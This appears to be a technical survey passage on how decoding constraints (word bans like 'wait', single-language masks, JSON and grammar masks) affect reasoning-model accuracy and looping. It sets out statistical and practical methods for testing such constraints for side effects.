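There is a good case that much of the reflection marked by words such as "wait" is unnecessary. In 6,023 outputs from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, Ding and colleagues found twice as many of these words in wrong answers as in right ones. When they inserted a single "wait" into outputs that had none, the model's probability of writing another rose about a hundredfold over the next 20 tokens. If a word becomes more likely just because it has already appeared, many of its uses probably have nothing to do with an error. The 32-billion-parameter models also lost little performance on mathematics under NoWait.

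The counts in wrong answers are the weakest part of this case, because hard problems lead to both more reflection and more mistakes. *s1* shows that long workings can accompany wrong answers even when the extra length does no harm. Muennighoff and colleagues used rejection sampling to get workings below a set length, and accuracy on AIME was higher when the limit was tighter. They suggest that short workings tend to be those that were on the right track from the start. But making the same model think longer by adding "Wait" also raised accuracy.

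The best evidence that reflection words help comes from blocking the end-of-thinking token with and without adding "Wait". The mask is the same in both cases, and adding the word raised accuracy by 2.8 points on MATH500 and 4.5 on GPQA. The large losses of distilled models under NoWait also suggest that these words help, but NoWait banned words such as "but" and "any" too, so it tested more than reflection.

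Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Know When to Stop*, found evidence for both sides. Explicit changes of strategy were 4.1 to 4.3 times as common in wrong workings as in correct ones. Recomputing numbers was also more common in wrong workings than in correct ones of similar length, though this comparison doesn't fully remove the effect of difficulty. Some workings reached the correct answer but went on to a wrong one. The researchers trained a model to avoid this by rewarding stretches of reasoning that led to a correct answer and penalizing those that led away from it. Its correct workings contained 0.92 resolved contradictions each, compared with 0.47 after ordinary reinforcement learning. Average accuracy rose by 0.5 to 1.3 points, depending on the version of reinforcement learning.

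Self-correction is useful in some places and wasteful in others, but a word ban applies equally to both. Ding and colleagues got better results by training their model on outputs with and without the banned words and rewarding the correct ones. This raised its average accuracy on the six tests from 41.5% to 44.7% and made its outputs about 16% shorter.

### Forcing one language

Some reasoning models switch between languages as they work. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, found that QwQ-32B-Preview mixed Chinese and English in 77.4% of its answers to Chinese versions of the MATH500 problems. They then masked all English words to make it reason only in Chinese.

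The mask lowered accuracy on MATH500 by 5.6 points, a statistically significant drop, but raised it on fill-in questions from the Chinese college entrance exam. Li, Xin and colleagues suggest that the model is better at the exam questions in Chinese, because it was probably trained on most of them in Chinese, but still habitually switches to English.

The Chinese-only mask forces the model to replace precise English terms. Without the mask, the model often writes "undefined" in the middle of a Chinese sentence. This word is a single token, while its Chinese equivalents take two and are more ambiguous. The model also introduces some of its checks with the English phrase "wait a minute", so the mask blocks some reflection words too. Li, Xin and colleagues acknowledge that a hard mask may itself lower accuracy, whatever the language.

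A small network, trained to predict whether a switch would help, was used to block some switches and force others. This raised accuracy by 1.6 points on MATH500 and 2.9 on the exam questions compared with no constraint, though the gains varied considerably between test splits.

Confining a model's reasoning to a language it handles well can greatly improve its accuracy. In *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) gave logic puzzles in six languages to three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1. They masked all but one writing system while the models reasoned, but did not restrict the final answer. For prompts in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, accuracy was lowest when the models had to reason in the script of the prompt, and rose significantly when they had to use Latin or Chinese characters. With Hindi prompts, forcing the models to use Latin script raised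 accuracy by 44% to 115% in relative terms. The analysis excludes runs that never reached an answer, so it could miss cases where the mask made a model loop.

Training results suggest that the mask isn't the only cause of these differences. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) reports that models trained to reason only in Korean were clearly less accurate, though the drop was smaller on questions about Korean culture. Models trained to reason in English while keeping key terms in Korean did best in most cases.

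### Why reasoning models loop

A constraint can also prevent a model from escaping a loop. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often open reasoning models loop without any constraint. It tested the models on AIME problems at temperatures from 0 to 1 and counted an output as a loop if a 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times.

Every model Pipis and colleagues tested looped at low temperature, with rates of 76% for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and 37% for the 32-billion-parameter version. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its outputs, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in 4%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of the hardest problems and 13% of the easiest. If it had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly, it would loop no more often than its teacher, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning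 are a key cause.

Greedy decoding can make a student model repeat itself when the student can't distinguish its teacher's correct next step from plausible alternatives. Suppose the teacher takes the correct step 70% of the time and restates a known fact 30% of the time. If the student can't tell the correct step from four other plausible ones, it spreads the 70% over all five, giving each a probability of 14%. Restating the fact still has a probability of 30%, so greedy decoding chooses it, and may choose it again at the next step. In one case, OpenThinker3-1.5B kept repeating that the two letters of each word were in alphabetical order. When QwQ-32B continued from the text just before that loop, it made progress.

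A second cause of looping is that the model tends to repeat the same small error whenever it faces a similar choice. The repetition then reinforces itself, as it does in ordinary text. Raising the temperature removes most loops, but Pipis and colleagues call this a stopgap because the smaller models' outputs remain much longer than their teacher's.

Pipis and colleagues' account of looping suggests how banning a word could cause loops, though they didn't test bans. Suppose a model that is repeating itself gives another repeat a probability of 0.90, "Wait" 0.08, and all other options that would end the loop 0.02. It then leaves the loop after about ten repeats on average. If the decoder bans "Wait", the chance of leaving falls to 2.2% per repeat, and the average rises to about 46 repeats. With top-p sampling at 0.95, the loop would never end at these probabilities, because rescaling after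 the ban raises the probability of another repeat to 0.978, and top-p then removes every other option.

A ban could also prevent loops, since Pipis and colleagues note that a model can repeat reflection and backtracking steps endlessly. The NoWait results show no sign that the ban caused many loops. A looping run usually continues to the length limit, so a large increase in loops would have lengthened the average output, which instead became shorter for every model.

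The risk of looping is clearer when the decoder blocks the end-of-thinking token, because a model with nothing left to work out would normally stop. Muennighoff and colleagues also used greedy decoding and a model trained on another model's reasoning, and Pipis and colleagues found that both make loops more common.

All these decoding experiments used models from 2024 and 2025. The 2026 study by Lee, Dai and colleagues changed the model's training instead of its decoder, so it doesn't show how newer models would respond to these constraints.

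## How to test a decoding constraint for side effects

A developer can't predict from published experiments what a constraint will do to a particular model, because similar masks helped some models and badly hurt others. The only way to find out is to test the constraint with the model and prompts it will be used with. Each check below misses failures that another can catch.

### Choose what to compare

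One way to test for side effects is to run the same prompts with and without the constraint, keeping the model, temperature and length limit the same. If the prompt also asks for a format such as JSON, a third run with neither the request nor the constraint helps separate the effect of asking for the format from the effect of enforcing it. Lee and colleagues left out the fourth combination, the constraint with a prompt that doesn't mention the format, because it produced incoherent text.

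Earlier studies disagree about whether asking for a format or enforcing it with a mask does more harm. When Lee and colleagues tested six open models on competition mathematics, asking for JSON lowered scores by 6.6 points on average, and the mask lowered them by another 4.3. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* compared the same three conditions on the same benchmark with six other models. In that study, the request lowered scores by about 3 points and the mask by about 20. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 71.4% with a plain prompt, 71.2% when the prompt described the JSON, and 43.6% with the mask. The studies used different models, schemas and scoring, so neither result can safely be applied to a new model.

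The next step is to pick out the unconstrained outputs that satisfy the rule. These are samples from the conditional distribution, so they show what the model writes when it complies without being forced. Suppose 400 of 1,000 unconstrained outputs are valid and 32 of those, or 8%, report the status "error". If 270 of 1,000 constrained outputs report an error, the constraint has more than tripled the rate among valid outputs. This comparison fails when compliance is rare, since 1,000 runs leave only ten outputs to compare if one in 100 complies. Nor does it establish that the conditional distribution is good. For Qwen3-8B's balanced brackets, almost all the outputs in that distribution were blank.

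Greedy decoding allows a stricter check. If the unconstrained output already satisfies the rule, a correct mask can't change it. If the output does change, the mask forbids more than the rule does, some other setting differs, or, occasionally, rounding errors changed the choice between nearly tied tokens. This check might have explained the large drop in Ray's calendar test.

You can also test for an overly strict mask without generating anything, by splitting known good outputs into tokens as the model would and feeding them to the mask one at a time. If the mask rejects a token, it would have blocked a good answer. In *Constrained LLM Generation over a Refinement Order of Grammar Fragments*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) check that each grammar accepts a set of real examples and rejects altered copies containing invented names before they use it. Such tests find only the mistakes that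 the examples cover.

### Log the feasible mass

At each step, save the feasible mass α along with the text. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* turns α into a cost that adds up over the whole text:

cost = log(1/α₁) + log(1/α₂) + … + log(1/α_T)

At each step, −log₂ α is one bit when α is 0.5 and 6.6 bits when α is 0.01. If these values add up to ten bits over a text, the text is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely with the mask as without it. The average total over many constrained outputs estimates the KL divergence of the masked distribution from the model's own.

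There's no established threshold below which α is harmful. It's reasonable to start by reading the text around every step where α is below 0.1, because the mask multiplies the allowed probabilities by more than ten there. Low values at the first token usually mean the model would have begun with prose. If they occur in the middle of words, the ban is probably taking effect too late, as it did when Mistral-7B had to write "brain" without an A.

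In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, the summed logarithm of the feasible mass correlated at 0.71 with whether the final answer was correct. But the paper says that this sum measures distortion, not correctness, and hard questions may lower both the sum and the chance of a correct answer. Choosing among five drafts by this sum also gave lower accuracy than a majority vote, at 47.0% versus 50.0% for a 3-billion-parameter model and 35.2% versus 39.4% for an 8-billion-parameter model.

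The log can raise false alarms, for example at an opening that every valid text shares, and it can miss a mistake made at a step where the mask removes nothing. It also requires the probability of every allowed token, which hosted services generally don't provide.

Sampling from a suspicious step can help separate harmless low values of α from harmful ones. The tester forces each of the most probable allowed tokens in turn, lets the model continue several times without the mask, and estimates the token's future validity as the fraction of results that are valid. If the estimates are similar across tokens, the mask isn't distorting that choice, however low α is.

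Nie and colleagues used such estimates to correct a toy model that wrote balanced brackets. Sampling eight continuations per token cut the model's distance to the conditional distribution from 0.418 to 0.018. But in general, eight are too few for a reliable estimate. A standard bound they cite requires about 740 continuations per token to guarantee an error below 0.05 with 95% confidence. If valid continuations are very rare, all 740 may fail, which shows only that the chance of a valid continuation is low.

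### Count the tokens the mask leaves

Zhang and colleagues use a related measure, free_bits, which ignores the model's probabilities:

free_bits = log₂|M₁| + log₂|M₂| + … + log₂|M_T|

Here |M_t| is the number of tokens the mask allows at step t. A step with one allowed token adds zero bits, and a step with 32,768 adds 15. The next table shows why the bit count doesn't measure harm. The feasible masses in the table are invented, but the 32,451 tokens come from a mask in the paper that accepts any identifier as a variable name.

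| What the mask allows | Tokens allowed | Bits | Feasible mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a closing brace, which the model was about to write | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Only an opening brace, where the model was about to write prose | 1 | 0 | 0.00001 |
| Any identifier, where the model was about to write a comment | 32,451 | 15 | 0.001 |

The first mask has almost no effect although it leaves no choice, and the third overrides the model although it leaves thousands.

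In the paper's own tests, tighter masks gave better results. Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, write code in TileLang, a language for programming graphics chips. They loosened the mask in stages, which raised free_bits from 92 to 287, 538 and 998. The share of programs that compiled was 100%, 100%, 67% and 0%, respectively. There were very few runs (the 67% is two out of three). The last drop happened because the loosest mask accepted any name for an operation's inputs, and the model used names that didn't exist.

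The same model also wrote database queries for 60 questions from the Spider benchmark. It answered 70% correctly with no mask, 0% with a mask that accepted any column name, and 100% with a mask that accepted only the columns of the right table. A developer who compared only the two masks wouldn't have learned that the looser one was far worse than no mask, although the unmasked run may also have used a different prompt. The tight mask did well partly because it contained information about the database. When free_bits is zero, the mask alone determines the answer. A low value is therefore a reason to check whether the answer came from the model or the mask, and whether it will still be right for the next request.

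### Count unfinished outputs and loops

For both runs, record how many outputs stop at the length limit, how many are empty, and how the lengths are distributed. Average length alone can hide a problem, since a few endless outputs may offset many truncated ones. Then regenerate the unfinished outputs with a higher limit. Slow answers will finish, as most of Claude Haiku's did in Fan's tests, while loops will run to the new limit.

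The share of invalid outputs under a grammar mask roughly measures how many texts were left unfinished. A correct mask never allows an invalid token, so an invalid output has usually been cut off. In a timing test on the 500 mathematics problems, *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* reports valid outputs in 90.8% of masked runs for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 98.0% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The other 46 Llama outputs probably never closed their JSON. This measure doesn't work for a mask that counts the remaining tokens and closes the JSON before they run out, because the outputs are then valid even when the text was cut short.

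If no failures occur in n runs, the highest failure rate p that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p is about 3/n

After 1,000 runs without a loop, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 loops a day for a service with a million daily requests. A single loop in 1,000 runs raises that limit to about 0.47%. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a loop.

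These limits hold only if the test prompts resemble the real ones. Running ten prompts 100 times each reveals little about how an eleventh will behave, and many of the reported whitespace loops depended on the wording of the prompt. A good test set therefore includes awkward requests, such as one that never mentions JSON or one whose correct answer doesn't fit the schema.

To detect loops automatically, Ginart and colleagues searched for any substring of at least three characters that occurs at least 20 times. That search alone would flag ordinary prose, where common words soon occur that often. They therefore also asked GPT-4o for a verdict, with instructions to ignore text that is merely repetitive and report only what looks like a malfunctioning model. A cheaper alternative is to count only repeats that follow directly after one another, which this regular expression finds if the dot also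 matches newlines:

`(.{3,}?)\1{19,}`

A check for passages that occur at least 20 times catches 60 newlines in a row, or the same sentence 20 times. It can miss the cycling loops that frequency penalties cause, since each word may repeat only about ten times. It also misses a model that keeps restating the same idea in different words. If outputs are limited to 24,000 tokens, it misses loops longer than 1,200 tokens too, because they can't occur 20 times. Compressing each output with gzip helps detect both cycling and long loops, because a text that shrinks far more than others of its length probably repeats itself.

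### Test accuracy on the same questions

Suppose a model answers 500 questions with and without a constraint, and its accuracy falls from 80% to 75%. The results might break down like this:

| | Right with constraint | Wrong with constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Right without constraint | 360 | 40 |
| Wrong without constraint | 15 | 85 |

McNemar's test, which Lee and colleagues use, considers only the 55 answers that changed. If the constraint made no difference, each of them would be equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. With b answers turning wrong and c turning right, the usual statistic is

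(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (25 − 1)² / 55 = 10.5

A value that high would arise by chance only about once in 1,000 tests (p ≈ 0.001). A test that treats the two runs as unrelated gives a p-value of about 0.06 for the same data, because it doesn't account for both runs using the same questions. The estimated loss is 5 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 8.

The confidence interval matters most when the test finds no significant difference. If a constraint turns six of 100 answers from right to wrong and three from wrong to right, the difference isn't significant, but the constraint could still be lowering accuracy by almost nine percentage points. Lee and colleagues compared free text with a required format in 144 combinations of open model, task, format and decoder. They found significant changes in 41 of the 48 combinations that used a 500-question mathematics test, but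 in only 7 of the 48 that used GPQA, which has 198 questions. GPQA's smaller size probably explains part of that gap.

Running many comparisons produces false alarms. At the usual threshold of p < 0.05, about 7 of Lee and colleagues' 144 comparisons would look significant by chance. They found 76 significant differences, and 72 of those were losses, so chance can't explain the overall pattern. But a developer who tries 20 settings should expect about one false alarm even if none has a real effect.

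Sampling alone changes some answers, so the number of changed answers doesn't by itself measure harm. Running the unconstrained model twice shows how many answers change without the constraint. In Lee and colleagues' tests, 25.9% of the answers that were right in free text became wrong under a format with a mask, and 24.1% became wrong without the mask. Scores can also vary between runs. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* gives masked accuracies of 43.6%, 41.4% and 37.8% in different tables for what appears to be the same model, method and set of problems.

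Scoring can create a difference even when the model's answers haven't changed. Lee and colleagues found that automatic scoring missed correct mathematical answers inside format markup, even after they had simplified the formulas, which exaggerated the loss. They switched to using a language model to judge whether two answers were mathematically equivalent. It's worth scoring every output twice, once as the receiving program would read it and once for its content.

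Where possible, a test should check whether an output gives the right result, not only whether it runs. On a harder set of Spider questions, 87% of the small Qwen model's unconstrained queries ran, but only 76% returned the right rows. Checking for error messages is not enough either, because eight of the 11 kinds of mistake that Zhang and colleagues observed in scripts for the build tool CMake produced none. For example, a misspelled variable became an empty string.

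### Ask people whether the output honors the rule's purpose

A search for the letter A misses a Cyrillic letter of the same shape. Some cases like this are easy to catch automatically. Stripping accents before the search reveals "Moná" as a violation, counting characters from unexpected alphabets finds the Cyrillic letters, and a spell checker flags "brn". None of these checks would detect that a model has replaced a banned "Wait" with "Hold on".

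People can judge such cases if they are asked whether the text meets the purpose of the rule. When a developer bans an insult to prevent abuse, raters should say whether the text is abusive, not whether the word appears. A separate quality score helps, as in the study of missing vowels, because a text can follow a rule perfectly and still be useless. It also helps to mix constrained and unconstrained texts in random order, without labels. Raters may still recognize a text without the letter E, so the comparison is rarely fully blind. Having two people rate each text shows how much the scores depend on the rater.

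Human ratings are expensive, so samples are usually small. If people read 100 texts and find no failures, up to 3% of outputs could still be bad. A language model can grade thousands of texts, but the format itself may affect its grades. Lee and colleagues checked for this by grading each text with and without its markup. A model may also accept a strange word that a person would find jarring, so a person needs to check a sample of its grades.

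### Vary the settings

A constraint that is harmless at one setting can cause problems at another. How a problem changes with the settings can also help identify its cause.

| Change | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Wider beam | Outputs become shorter or empty | The most probable permitted texts are bad |
| Higher temperature | Loops disappear | Greedy decoding keeps choosing the same continuation |
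| Stronger repetition penalty | Odd words and misspelled names appear | The penalty is suppressing tokens the text needs |
| Higher length limit | Accuracy recovers | The old limit cut off good answers |

These settings interact, so changing one at a time can miss a bad combination. Ginart and colleagues tested each penalty strength at a series of temperatures from 0 to 1. Even a grid of six strengths and five temperatures requires 30 runs through the test set. The best score in such a grid is partly due to chance, so it needs confirming on new questions.

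Varying how strict the rule is can also be useful. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* changed an answer field in a JSON schema from any string to an integer. Accuracy on school mathematics fell from 49.4% to 45.9% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 81.6% to 63.0% for a 3-billion-parameter model. The second drop may be overstated, because in the paper's main results the 3-billion-parameter model scores 73.2% with the string schema, and 81.6% is the score of the 7-billion-parameter model.

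### Measure the distance on a small set of texts

If a rule permits only a few thousand texts, a developer can calculate the distortion exactly:

1. List every valid text and all the ways the tokenizer can split it that the mask allows.
2. Compute the model's probability for each one, and divide by their sum. This gives the conditional distribution.
3. Divide each original probability by the product of the feasible masses along the way. This gives the distribution under local masking.
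4. Add up the probabilities of the different splits of each text, then compute the total variation distance between the two distributions.

If a schema has a free-text field, the list of outputs it allows is endless. Testers can replace the field with a few typical values and test that smaller schema instead. The result covers the structure and the fixed choices, but not the text that people would actually write in the field.

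Estimating the distance from samples is easier but adds noise. Nie and colleagues measured a distance of 0.014 for a method that samples exactly from the conditional distribution, using 10,000 samples drawn from 988 possible texts, even though the true distance was zero. Any estimate therefore needs a baseline, such as the measured distance for an equally large sample from the conditional distribution. For one set of 24 JSON texts, the paper reports 0.601 for the exact method in one table and 0.006 in another. It attributes the high figure to chance, but 5,000 independent samples drawn from 24 texts should give an error of about 0.03 at most, so the 0.601 is probably a mistake or comes from far fewer usable samples.

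Nie and colleagues also varied the temperature of a simple character-level model on four small JSON sets. The distortion got slightly worse as the temperature fell, with the average distance rising from 0.62 at a temperature of 1 to 0.64 at 0.7 and 0.69 at 0.3. A measurement at one temperature may therefore not hold at another.

### What existing benchmarks leave out

*JSONSchemaBench* (2025) compares tools that enforce JSON schemas and distinguishes three kinds of coverage. A tool has declared coverage of a schema if it processes the schema without rejecting it or crashing. It has empirical coverage if its outputs in the experiment match the schema. It has true coverage if its mask allows every text that matches the schema and no others. The benchmark also reports a compliance rate, which estimates how reliably a tool produces matching output once it has accepted a schema.

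Only true coverage would reveal a mask that is too strict. Suppose a schema allows the values "pass", "fail" and "unknown", but the tool's mask omits "unknown". Every output still matches the schema, so the tool scores perfectly on empirical coverage and compliance, even though it forces the model to choose "pass" or "fail" in every uncertain case. *JSONSchemaBench* acknowledges that true coverage is hard to measure, because a schema can allow infinitely many texts. Checking whether the mask accepts known good outputs is a partial substitute.

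Other tests used in this research have different gaps:

| Test | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage in *JSONSchemaBench* | Whether a tool accepts a schema and its outputs match | Wrong values, shifted probabilities, valid texts that the mask forbids |
| MATH-500 and GPQA | Whether answers are correct | Rare loops, damage to ordinary prose |
| Spider | Whether a query returns the right rows | Errors in free text, problems with other databases |
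| Small sets of brackets or JSON texts | Distance from the conditional distribution | Wrong answers, long outputs, free text |

The accuracy benchmarks are too small to rule out rare failures. Finding no loops in GPQA's 198 questions is compatible with a loop rate of 1.5%, and finding none in the 500 mathematics problems is compatible with a rate of 0.6%. None of the four tests in the table uses human judges to check whether an output serves the purpose of a ban, so a developer who forbids words or letters has to build that test.
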